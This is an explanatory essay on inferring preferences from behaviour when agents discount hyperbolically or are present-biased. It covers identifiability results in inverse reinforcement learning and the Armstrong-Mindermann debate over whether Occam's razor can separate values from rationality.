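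*Commitments and Weak Resolve* (Kopylov and Noor, 2016) describes a person who refuses restrictions for another reason. A compulsive gambler would rather go to the theatre than gamble to excess. But when he has to choose between the theatre and the casino, he tells himself that a little recreational gambling is fine, or that he will find something else to do at the casino. He goes there and gambles to excess, as he always does.

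The observer can distinguish the gambler from someone drawn to the temptation itself by offering a place where the only option is to gamble heavily. The gambler would choose the theatre instead, since he wants the casino only for the harmless evening he imagines. But the woman in Noor's example would choose even a restaurant that serves only burgers over the salad, because that restaurant's attraction is also 11.2.

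Kopylov and Noor add an earlier stage, at which the person chooses the set of menus he will later choose from. On Monday, the gambler may foresee that he will talk himself into going to the casino on Friday, and pay to have his theatre ticket booked immediately. A naïve gambler would not pay, because he expects to resist the casino on Friday. But the model assumes that the gambler is clear-headed on Monday, and Noor's objection applies to that choice too. If the casino already appeals to him on Monday, the observer has to offer him the choice even earlier.

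## Inferring rewards from an agent whose plans change over time

Menu choices help only if someone can offer the agent a menu. An observer who has only a record of her actions must infer her rewards from it, which requires assuming a planner, the rule that turns her rewards into behaviour. Suppose he has the planner exactly right, including how she weighs the future, whether she foresees her own changes of mind, and how noisy her choices are. Suppose too that he can watch her indefinitely, so he knows how often she takes each action in each situation. Economists call the reward function identified if only one fits what he knows, and partially identified if several do.

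### What remains uncertain even when plans never change

A reward function of zero everywhere explains whatever a perfectly rational agent does, because it makes every policy equally good. To rule out this reward function, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, as Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) describe in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*. But an observer can hardly check whether the true reward function has this property without already knowing what it is.

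Noise helps more. A noisily rational agent with zero rewards would choose all her actions equally often, so an observer who sees her favour one of them can rule out zero. But the frequencies compare only actions that are available in the same state, and that leaves a whole family of reward functions which no amount of data can separate. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and let

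r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − δ E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the states that might come next. This change is known as potential shaping. It pays the agent a bonus for being in a state and charges her in advance for the discounted bonus of the state she goes to. Along any plan that starts in s₀ the bonuses and charges cancel:

Φ(s₀) − δΦ(s₁) + δ[Φ(s₁) − δΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀)

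Every plan from s₀ gains the same amount, so her choices stay the same. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this for noisily rational agents and reports the converse, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002. If two reward functions produce the same noisy behaviour, they differ by some potential. Kang also proves that the economists' interpretation of the noise and the one common in inverse reinforcement learning imply exactly the same behaviour, so it is impossible to tell from actions alone which is right.

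Suppose a woman decides each week whether to be in town or at her cottage, and her discount factor is 0.5 per week. Here are two accounts of what she values.

| Where she is | What she does | If she enjoys the cottage | If she enjoys the drive there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town | Stays | 1 | 1 |
| Town | Drives to the cottage | 0 | 3 |
| Cottage | Stays | 3 | 0 |
| Cottage | Drives back to town | 0 | −6 |

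Shaping the rewards in the second-to-last column with a potential of 0 for the town and −6 for the cottage gives the last column. On the first account, driving to the cottage and staying for good is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, while spending one more week in town first is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. On the second account, the drive itself is worth 3 and no reward follows, and waiting a week is again worth 2.5. At the cottage, staying beats leaving by 4.5 on both accounts. With σ equal to 1, both accounts therefore predict that she leaves in about 62 percent of the weeks she starts in town and stays in about 99 percent of the weeks she starts at the cottage.

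As long as nothing changes, the observer can use either account to predict her. But suppose an adviser thinks she neglects the future and uses a discount factor of 0.9 to work out what she should do. If she enjoys the cottage, going there for good is worth 27 and staying in town for good is worth only 10. If she enjoys the drive, she should stay in town, or drive back if she is at the cottage. So the adviser would give opposite advice depending on which account he picked.

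Economists usually resolve this by fixing the reward of one action in each state. If the observer knows that staying in town is worth 1 and driving back is worth 0, only the first account fits. Kang's example is John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, where the researcher specifies the cost of a new engine instead of estimating it. If the observer guesses the fixed rewards wrong, he infers a shaped version of the true rewards. He won't notice the error until he uses the inferred rewards with a different discount factor or in different circumstances.

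### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent

The bonuses and charges cancel because the agent applies the same discount to each additional week. More generally, let d(t) be the weight she gives to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Strotz showed in 1955 that if d is not exponential, there is some choice in which she will reverse her plan.

To see why, compare a reward of 1 on some future day with a reward of y on the day after. When the earlier day is t days off, she prefers to wait if y × d(t + 1) is more than d(t), so her preference depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). Since t shrinks as the days pass, her preference stays the same for every possible y only if the ratio is the same for every t, which requires d(t) = δᵗ for some δ. With the hyperbolic function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the ratio falls from 2/3 when the earlier reward is one day off to 1/2 on the day itself, which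 produces reversals like the one in Thaler's apple example. Someone who gives full weight to the next few days and none to anything later will also reverse her plans, because the ratio is 1 before her horizon and 0 at it.

### Three women at the gym

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym to show how such reversals affect behaviour. Joining the gym has a reward of −1. A member can then exercise, which has a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, which has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The discount function is 1/(1 + t).

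| Plan | Value before joining | Value once she is a member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't join | 0 | |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Join, exercise and enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Before joining a gym, a woman's best plan is to join and exercise, but once she has joined, going home looks better to her. A resolute woman joins and exercises anyway. A naïve woman joins intending to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated woman foresees that she would pay the fee and go home, so she doesn't join. All three have the same rewards and discount function, and they would behave alike if they discounted exponentially.

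An observer knows that joining is worth −1 and the benefits are worth 30, and wants to infer from each woman's choices how much she dislikes exercise. He wrongly assumes that the women discount exponentially, with a factor of 0.9.

The sophisticated woman stays away, so he concludes that −1 + 0.9e + 0.81 × 30 is at most 0, where e is the reward for exercise. He therefore puts e at −25.9 or lower, when it is really −16, and overestimates her dislike of exercise by more than 60 percent. No value of e explains the naïve woman's behaviour, because joining and going home is worth −1 at any exponential discount factor and staying away is worth 0. He has to suppose that she made a mistake or that she enjoys having a membership card, and even then he will put e at −27 or lower to explain why she went home. The resolute woman's behaviour implies only that e is at least −25.9, which is true. But he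 will also think that she wants to exercise once she gets to the gym, though she would rather go home.

His error about the sophisticated woman depends on how patient he thinks she is. If he assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the true rewards explain her choices perfectly, because joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 beforehand, and exercising is worth −1 to a member. He would then be right about the exercise but would still misjudge her patience. An exponential discounter with that factor gives a reward ten steps away a weight of about 0.001, while this woman gives it 1/11, or about 0.09. Anyone using his estimate to decide whether she should have a pension would think she hardly cared about one.

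### What the right planner leaves open

Suppose the observer drops the exponential assumption and learns which type each woman is. To make each type's choices noisy, Skalse and Abate put that type's own Q values into the Boltzmann formula. A naïve agent values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the plan she expects to follow. A sophisticated agent instead adds the discounted value of what she will really do. Joining is therefore worth 1 to the naïve woman and −1 to the sophisticated one, while exercising is worth −1 to both once they are members. With σ equal to 1, the naïve woman joins about 73 percent of the time and the sophisticated woman about 27 percent, and as members they both exercise about 27 percent of the time. In this model, the sophisticated woman ignores her own noise when she plans and treats it as certain that she will go home.

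Skalse and Abate prove that for either type, reward functions r and r′ produce the same behaviour exactly when some potential Φ satisfies

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Q and Q′ are that type's values under r and r′. They call this naïve or sophisticated potential shaping. One half of the proof is short, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between Q values in the same state. For the other half, they have to show that a suitable r′ exists for every potential. The earlier formula for r′ no longer works, since the bonuses and charges don't cancel under other discount functions, and no equally simple formula replaces it. Instead they construct r′ backwards from the last step. This requires a task that ends within a fixed number of steps, which hyperbolic discounting calls for anyway: the weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to more than any number,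 so an endless series of equal rewards would have infinite value.

The gym example is small enough to do this by hand. We can set the potential to −30 in the state where a woman enjoys the benefits and 0 elsewhere, which makes the benefits worth 0. Exercise must keep its value of −1 for a member, and since the benefits that follow no longer add anything, its reward must be −1. Joining must keep its value of 1 for the naïve woman and −1 for the sophisticated one. Under the new rewards, the best action after joining is to go home, so these values become the rewards for joining.

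| | True rewards | Rival for the naïve woman | Rival for the sophisticated woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joining | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise (13) | Join and go home (1) | Don't join (0) |

The observer therefore can't distinguish the naïve woman from someone who likes being a member, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of it, because both join 73 percent of the time and exercise on 27 percent of their visits. He also can't tell what she meant to do when she joined. With the true rewards, she joins because she plans to exercise, but with the rival rewards she plans from the start to go home, which is worth 1 to her, against 0.5 for exercising. So if he wanted only to help her keep her first plan, he could watch her for years without learning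 what it was, and he would do better to ask her on the day she joins.

The sophisticated woman looks like someone who has no use for a gym. The offers described in the previous section would help tell the difference. If the gym sold a membership that forced her to exercise, it would be worth 1 to her under the true rewards and −1.5 under the rival ones, so her answer would show which rewards she has. Her ordinary behaviour can't show this, because her only way of dealing with her future self is to stay away from the gym.

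### Using the rewards with another discount function

An observer can often leave an exponential discounter's discount factor unchanged, and the ambiguity is then harmless as long as her circumstances also stay the same. With the women at the gym, he has a reason to change the discount function, because theirs ranks the same options differently at different times. The obvious way to judge what would be best for them is to keep the rewards he has inferred and apply exponential discounting, much as the long-run criterion sets β to 1.

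Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards he has inferred are in general too uncertain for this. Let f be the planner that produced the behaviour, with discount function d₁, and let g be the planner he wants to apply, with discount function d₂. Each can be resolute, naïve or sophisticated, with any amount of noise. Unless d₁ and d₂ agree at every delay that could arise, there is an environment in which every reward function R₁ has a rival R₂ such that

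f(R₁) = f(R₂) but g(R₁) ≠ g(R₂).

The proof uses a simple environment in which the agent can either stop at once or set out on a path with no further choices. The observer builds the rival by adding x to the reward for stopping and x/d₁(t) to the reward t steps along the path. Someone who discounts by d₁ values both additions at x, so her behaviour doesn't change. Someone who discounts by d₂ values the second addition at x × d₂(t)/d₁(t), which differs from x. For example, adding 1 to the reward for stopping and 5 to the reward four steps along the path makes no difference to an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t). An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 values the 5 at about 3.3, so the same change moves her towards setting out. By making x large enough, or negative enough, the observer can make either choice best for her.

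Skalse and Abate prove a second result that extends beyond this specially built environment to almost every task that must end. If the agent's actions can make at least one state other than the end more or less likely, the same ambiguity arises whenever d₁(1) and d₂(1) differ, that is, whenever the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For a woman with the discount function 1/(1 + t), that weight is 1/2. Her behaviour therefore leaves the best exponential policy undetermined in nearly every such task at every discount factor except 0.5. Even at 0.5 it does so in some tasks, because she gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3 and the exponential discounter gives it 1/4.

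These theorems prove that rival explanations exist, but not that they are plausible. In the rival explanation of the naïve woman's behaviour, she enjoys owning a membership that she never uses. An observer can reject this explanation by assuming that nobody values a membership for its own sake, but that assumption doesn't come from her behaviour. The theorems also don't cover an observer who keeps the discount function and changes only the type, for example to predict what the naïve woman would do if she became resolute. He may fail in the gym example too, because her first plan is to exercise under one reward function and to go home under the other.

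### Agents who keep to the first plan

Both results about changing the discount function cover resolute agents. But Skalse and Abate could not describe exactly which reward functions fit a resolute agent's behaviour, because what she does in a state can depend on how long ago she made her plan. They leave that question open.

Suppose she reaches a counter where she can take a reward of 2 now or 3 a day later, and her discount function is again 1/(1 + t). If she makes her plan when she arrives, she compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If she made her plan two days earlier, she compared 2/3 with 3/4, so she waits for the 3. An observer who doesn't know when she made her plan will see her make opposite choices at the same counter.

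If he does know, he may learn more from her than from the others. Call the two rewards x and y, and suppose that noise affects her choices in proportion to the values as she judged them when planning. He can work out x − y/2 from the choices she makes on arrival, and x/3 − y/4 from those she planned two days earlier. With the numbers above, these are 1/2 and −1/12, so x must be 2 and y must be 3. He would learn only x − y/2 from a naïve or sophisticated woman, however often he watched her. From an exponential discounter who judged everything from the start, he would learn x − δy and the same quantity multiplied by δ², which adds nothing.

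This also blocks the general proof. A potential for a resolute agent would have to vary with time as well as with the state, but a reward function can't vary with time, so many potentials have no corresponding reward function. The range of rewards that fit her behaviour may be narrower than for the other types, but the argument doesn't show how much narrower.

Cao and colleagues prove a much more favourable result for an investor who divides her wealth between a bond and a stock and decides how much to spend. The weights she puts on different dates can follow almost any pattern, such as rising in the years when her children go to college. She fixes them at the start and keeps to them, so she is resolute in the sense used here. The observer knows how the market behaves but not her weights, her utility from spending or her utility from the wealth she ends with. If her policy meets certain conditions,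 the observer can infer all three from it, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

The inference begins at the end of the plan. The share of her wealth that she then keeps in the stock shows how she feels about risk, which gives the shape of her utility from final wealth. What she spends at that point connects this to her utility from spending. The way her spending and investment change over time then reveals the weights. In the simplest case she has no spending and no discounting, and her utility from wealth x is x^θ/θ for some θ between 0 and 1. Her best share in the stock is

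m / [v(1 − θ)]

where m is the stock's average return above the bond's and v is the variance of its return. If m is 0.02, v is 0.04 and she keeps all her wealth in the stock, θ must be 0.5.

The observer can infer this much because the model is so restrictive. Spending 100 gives her the same utility whatever the date and however rich she is, and only the weight on that utility changes. In the gym example, every action in every state could have its own reward. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows what she would do at every date, at every level of wealth and with every weight she might put on the present, whereas a brokerage's records would show only the one path a real client took.

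### Learning the bias and the rewards together

In practice the observer seldom knows how biased an agent is. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman made an early attempt to infer preferences and biases together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their Bayesian approach starts with a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and discounting, then raises the probability of the combinations that predict the observed choices well.

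At the gym, this approach would quickly rule out a patient exponential discounter with the true rewards, who would almost always exercise. But if the observer initially thinks the naïve woman is equally likely to have the true rewards or the rival ones, he will still think so after a thousand visits, because both predict the same frequencies. Skalse and Abate note that neither this work nor the few later methods that allow hyperbolic discounting gave a formal account of what the data can identify.

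Whether an agent is naïve or sophisticated can be as hard to infer as its rewards. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, adapt an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin about someone who has to write a report. Say that writing it costs her 1 on Thursday and 1.5 on Friday, and that she has quasi-hyperbolic present bias with β equal to 0.5 and δ equal to 1. On Thursday, Friday's cost counts as 0.75, so she waits, whether she is naïve or sophisticated. If she is sophisticated, she knows that the cost will feel higher on Friday, but on Thursday she still counts it as 0.75.

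If she can also write the report on Saturday, at a cost of 2.25, the two types act differently. On Thursday, the naïve woman waits because she expects to write it on Friday. On Friday she compares 1.5 with half of 2.25 and waits again. The sophisticated woman foresees that she would wait on Friday, so on Thursday she compares 1 with half of 2.25 and writes the report. Someone with no present bias would also write it on Thursday, so an observer who saw only this choice might think that she had none.

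Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a sophisticated agent may complete a task for one reward but refuse it for a larger one. Suppose that starting a project costs a woman 6 today, and finishing it costs her 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. She receives the prize the day after she finishes, and β is again 0.5.

| Prize | Sophisticated woman | Naïve woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | Starts and finishes tomorrow | Starts, puts off finishing, then gives up |
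| 21 | Doesn't start | Starts, puts off finishing, then finishes late |

With a prize of 19, the sophisticated woman knows that she would give up on the last day, when finishing would cost 10 and the prize would count as only 9.5. She will therefore finish on time tomorrow, so starting is worth −6 + 0.5 × (19 − 6) = 0.5, and she starts. A prize of 21 is just enough to make her finish on the last day. She will therefore put the work off tomorrow, so starting is worth −6 + 0.5 × (21 − 10) = −0.5, and she does not start. The larger prize removes the risk of giving up, which would have made her finish on time. An observer who assumed that people work harder for larger prizes might conclude that she disliked money.

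In all these examples the observer knows how burdensome the work is, but usually he sees only when someone finishes it. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask what he can learn from the timing. Each day until a deadline, a person can do a task or leave it for later. The net benefit of doing it varies randomly from day to day, and only she sees it. To make the inference easier, Heidhues and Strack assume that the benefit comes from the same distribution every day, and that the observer knows the exact probability of her finishing on each day if she hasn't finished before.

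People may delay a task because they are present-biased and its cost is immediate, or because they are patient and tomorrow might be a better day. Suppose someone must do a task today or tomorrow, and she does it today half the time. She may have no present bias and face a cost each day that is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Tomorrow's cost is 4 on average, so she acts today if the cost is 3. Or she may have a β of 0.5 and face a cost of 1 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 11 a quarter of the time. Tomorrow's cost is again 4 on average, but she halves it to 2 when deciding today, so she acts only if today's cost is 1. If it is 3, she procrastinates, but her recorded choice is the same as on a day when she is right to wait.

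Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. For any β and δ, and however well the agent foresees her own behaviour, the chance that she finishes never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, if the observed chances never fall, then for any β and δ, some distribution of benefits explains them exactly, whether the observer assumes she is sophisticated or fully naïve. He therefore can't infer anything about present bias from a rising chance, although a falling one would count against the whole model, at least if he is watching one person and not a mixed group. Abbring and colleagues' model has the same weakness.

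Researchers have nevertheless treated people who choose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators, and have estimated β by assuming a particular distribution for the unseen costs. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias, so β is 1, and her payoffs follow a uniform distribution. An analyst who knows δ and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes one of four other common distributions, estimates a β between 0.561 and 0.819, depending on the distribution and on how sophisticated he assumes she is. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that he probably wouldn't notice the mistake in real data.

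In the same model, a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because an extra day might be a more convenient one for doing the task. Yet some students do commit themselves to early deadlines, and other researchers have used this to identify people who know that they procrastinate. Heidhues and Strack conclude that these students either don't have quasi-hyperbolic preferences or expect their circumstances to change. Students who set no early deadline may be just as aware of their present bias.

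An observer can infer more if he also learns what it is worth to the person, each day, to still have the task ahead of her. For a tax return, he could ask how much she would pay to have someone else file it immediately. If she is waiting for a better day, the value of waiting should drop quickly near the deadline. If she is present-biased, it drops more slowly. Heidhues and Strack derive exactly which values of β and δ fit such answers for a sophisticated person. In their example, answers from 5 days don't usefully narrow the range of β, while answers from 20 days narrow it closely, if the observer already knows δ and every answer is exact.

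## Testing whether behaviour can separate values from rationality

In the last section the observer usually knew how an agent turned her rewards into actions. In practice he would have to work that out from the same behaviour he uses to infer the rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that he can't infer both the rewards and how she acts on them from behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, but part of that argument rests on a conjecture that other people dispute.

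They give the observer every advantage. He knows the environment, so he knows what each action leads to. He also knows the agent's whole policy, so he would know that the father driving to the beach really would turn the car around. Since he can already predict everything the agent will do, he has nothing more to learn by watching. He only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that

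p(R) = π

Any pair that satisfies this equation is a decomposition of the policy.

### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

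The result doesn't depend on the seemingly contrived planner that ignores rewards. Suppose the man with the bank card makes only two choices, whether to hand it over at noon and whether to ask for it at midnight, so he has four possible policies. If each of the four actions can have a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 reward functions, and a planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners map it to the man's actual policy. So if the observer initially considers every planner equally likely, whatever the man values, seeing the man's entire policy doesn't change the observer's beliefs about those values.

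An observer can't learn anything about an agent's rewards without considering some planners more likely than others before seeing the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### The bound on regret

If a helper who has to act for the man can't rule out any reward function, no policy, however cautious, is sure to do fairly well whatever the man values. Regret is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. In the helper's situation, for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for machines whose reward signal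 may be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between the value M of the best policy and the value m of the worst, then M − m is the largest possible regret. A helper whose policy is worth v under R has regret M − v. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth −m, the helper's is worth −v, and his regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret.

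Suppose the friend must decide at midnight whether to return the card. Returning it is worth either 1 or −1 to the man, and refusing is worth the opposite. If the friend always refuses, his regret is 0 in one case and 2 in the other. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example of an agent that doesn't know which of two states it is supposed to be in. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value either way.

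This worst case doesn't show that the friend is likely to be so wrong. It applies only while he considers both a reward function and its reverse possible, so to avoid it he needs a reason other than the man's behaviour to rule one out.

### Why watching in more environments doesn't help

Other ambiguities are easier to deal with. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls an ambiguity representational if it would persist in every environment. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which policy is best, so it changes only the units. An ambiguity is experimental if it persists because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose what each action leads to can remove experimental ambiguity with a small number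 of experiments, provided the agent acts optimally in all of them. For noisily rational agents, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough.

The woman with the cottage is an example. Her ordinary behaviour fits both a love of the cottage and a love of the drive there. Suppose a flood closes the road halfway, so that anyone who sets out ends up back in town. If she enjoys the drive, setting out is worth 3 and staying in town is worth 1, so she will usually go. If she enjoys the cottage, setting out is worth 0 and she will usually stay.

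But this test works only if she tends to choose what she values. A woman who hated the drive and always chose what she liked least would also set out. An agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R make the same choice in every possible environment, including those that offer to restrict the agent's options. When we took a woman's willingness to pay for a menu without burgers as a sign of temptation, we assumed that in the morning she paid for what she wanted.

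This is why *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts Armstrong and Mindermann's work, in which the observer has to learn the planner and the rewards together, with attempts to improve an assumed planner by adding knowledge of human behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour also does not fully determine an agent's beliefs about the world. The man may want his card only because he wrongly believes that taxis no longer take cash. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, such a belief is part of the planner.

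### Six decompositions of one evening

Suppose that if the man gets his card back, he will have more drinks, which are worth 4 to him at the time, and lose money, which is worth −6 to him the next day. He has present bias with β = 0.5 and foresees what he will do. At noon both effects lie in the future, so having the card that night is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 to him, and he gives it away. At midnight it is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, so he asks for it back. Here are this decomposition and five others that also fit his choices.

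| Planner | Reward function | Why he acts as he does | What the friend should do at midnight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present-biased | Drinks 4, lost money −6 | The money counts for less at midnight | Refuse |
| Rational | Parting with the card at noon 1, getting it back at midnight 1 | He wants each thing when he does it | Return the card |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | He would do the same whatever he valued | Either |
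| Greedy | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | He takes the act with the highest immediate reward | Either |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | He takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | Either |
| Present-biased, reversed | Drinks −4, lost money 6 | He does the opposite of what a present-biased man with these values would do | Return the card |

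The last row negates both the planner and the rewards in the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat that function's negative. Negating the man's rewards as well cancels this out, so his behaviour stays the same, but what is good for him changes. Getting the card back leaves him 2 worse off overall by the first row's rewards and 2 better off by the last row's.

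Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The observer can build all three from the man's policy without understanding anything about him, and could do the same with a thermostat's policy.

### Ruling out contrived explanations by their length

Most people would dismiss the last four rows as contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann claim that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't work here. The claim is surprising because scientists use this rule to dismiss contrived theories when they choose among the endlessly many curves that fit any finite set of measurements.

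They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a thousand alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it. An observer who strictly follows Occam's razor gives an explanation with an n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

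The length of a program depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, which *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states, a change of language changes complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. But the constant can be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes a huge program. To exclude such tricks, they list a few basic operations:

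- applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy
- turning a policy into the indifferent planner that always produces it, or into the reward function that pays 1 for obeying it
- attaching a zero reward function or a greedy planner
- reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function.

A language is c-reasonable if combining these operations to turn a decomposition into a degenerate one, or into its reverse, always adds at most c bits. Each operation takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language.

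They prove in Proposition 7 that the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest decomposition. The proof starts with the shortest program, n bits long, that outputs a decomposition of the policy. Added instructions apply the decomposition's planner to its rewards, turn the resulting policy into an indifferent planner and attach zero rewards. The new program outputs the indifferent pair, so that pair has a complexity of at most n + c. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

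Proposition 8 is that the lengths of a decomposition and its reverse differ by at most c bits, because reversing the signs of either one gives the other and adds at most c bits.

How much these propositions prove depends on the size of c. If c is 20, a degenerate pair could be 20 bits longer than the sensible one, and a strict follower of Occam's razor would then think it about a million times less likely. Proposition 7 therefore undermines the razor only if the sensible pair isn't the shortest. Proposition 8 is a stronger objection, because there is no general reason for the sensible version to be shorter than its reverse. The reverse of maximising rewards, for example, is minimising costs, and engineers describe controllers in either way, with neither description naturally longer.

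### The conjecture that the sensible pair is complex

Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition sensible if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. Their Conjecture 9 is that a sensible decomposition is markedly more complex than the simplest one. They offer three arguments for this but don't claim to prove it, since a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would already solve most of the problem.

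Human biases are intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition of behaviour into values and rationality has to specify the strength of this effect, and of every other bias, for each person in each situation. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because the agent never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs and makes the same mistake at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

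They also argue that people's judgements of each other depend on more than the behaviour they observe. Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which a common pattern of choice violates the standard theory of risk, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The order of the questions also affects which values people report. A decomposition of behaviour into values and rationality therefore includes information about whoever made it. They note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without agreeing on one.

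Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong in 2019 that this argument does not establish its conclusion. He accepts that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest decomposition, but argues that the simplest one could still be the sensible one. If so, the shortest way to build a degenerate pair is to start from the sensible pair and add to it, and an observer who went through all decompositions from shortest to longest would reach the sensible pair first.

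He answers each argument. Behaviour comes from a brain, so every way of generating it is complex, and the intricacy of human biases counts against the sensible decomposition only if some other way is shorter. Every program that generates the policy, including the shortest, contains information that the policy lacks, so the sensible decomposition is not unusual in this. The failure to find a simple method after a long search proves little, because physicists haven't found a complete theory either and still trust Occam's razor.

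Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, much as the observer explains a policy by a planner and rewards. They could instead suppose that the universe began empty and that a single law lists everything that ever happens. That explanation is also only slightly longer than the best one, since the law can use the best explanation to generate its list.

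### Which premise carries the dispute

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, whereas the observer already knows what the man would do in every circumstance. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the right laws to work out what would have happened otherwise, and I think Armstrong's answer only partly addresses this. But the two cases still differ, because an experiment can sometimes test physical theories that predict different results, while the six decompositions of the evening predict the same result for every experiment and differ only on what would be good for the man.

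Armstrong's main defence of the conjecture is about information. A sensible pair determines the man's policy and also his biases, so its program must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. If K stands for complexity and b for a full description of his biases, then, apart from small terms,

K(sensible pair) ≥ K(π) + K(b given π)

The simplest decomposition has a complexity of about K(π). The conjecture is therefore true if no short program could compute the man's biases from his behaviour. Armstrong concedes that such a program might exist, but counts the failure to find one as evidence that none does.

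That evidence is weak, because we would expect people to have failed whether or not Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. If it is true, there is a short program that goes through the decompositions in order of length and stops at the first one that reproduces the behaviour. The program takes only a few lines to write, but its search is hopelessly long. The argument from disagreement is stronger. If Americans and Indians decompose the same behaviour differently, at most one of their decompositions is the shortest, so Occam's razor can't justify both.

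In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates his case and tells a doubtful reader that full rationality explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation with biases. This isn't obvious, because a bias can shorten an explanation. Suppose the man reverses himself about 40 things, from drinks to alarm clocks, and describing each reversal as a pair of separate tastes takes 50 bits. The rewards for a rational planner then take 2,000 bits. If a rule for present bias takes 300 bits and an ordinary value for each thing takes 20, the present-biased pair takes only 1,100. The greedy planner's reward can include the same rule by rewarding whatever a present-biased man with those values would do, but if this takes 30 extra bits, that pair takes 1,130.

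Now suppose that a 1,000-bit program reproduces his behaviour from habits and cues, without representing anything he values. Describing it as an indifferent planner with zero rewards takes 1,030 bits. Someone who applied Occam's razor strictly would favour this description over the present-biased pair by a factor of 2⁷⁰ and conclude that the man values nothing.

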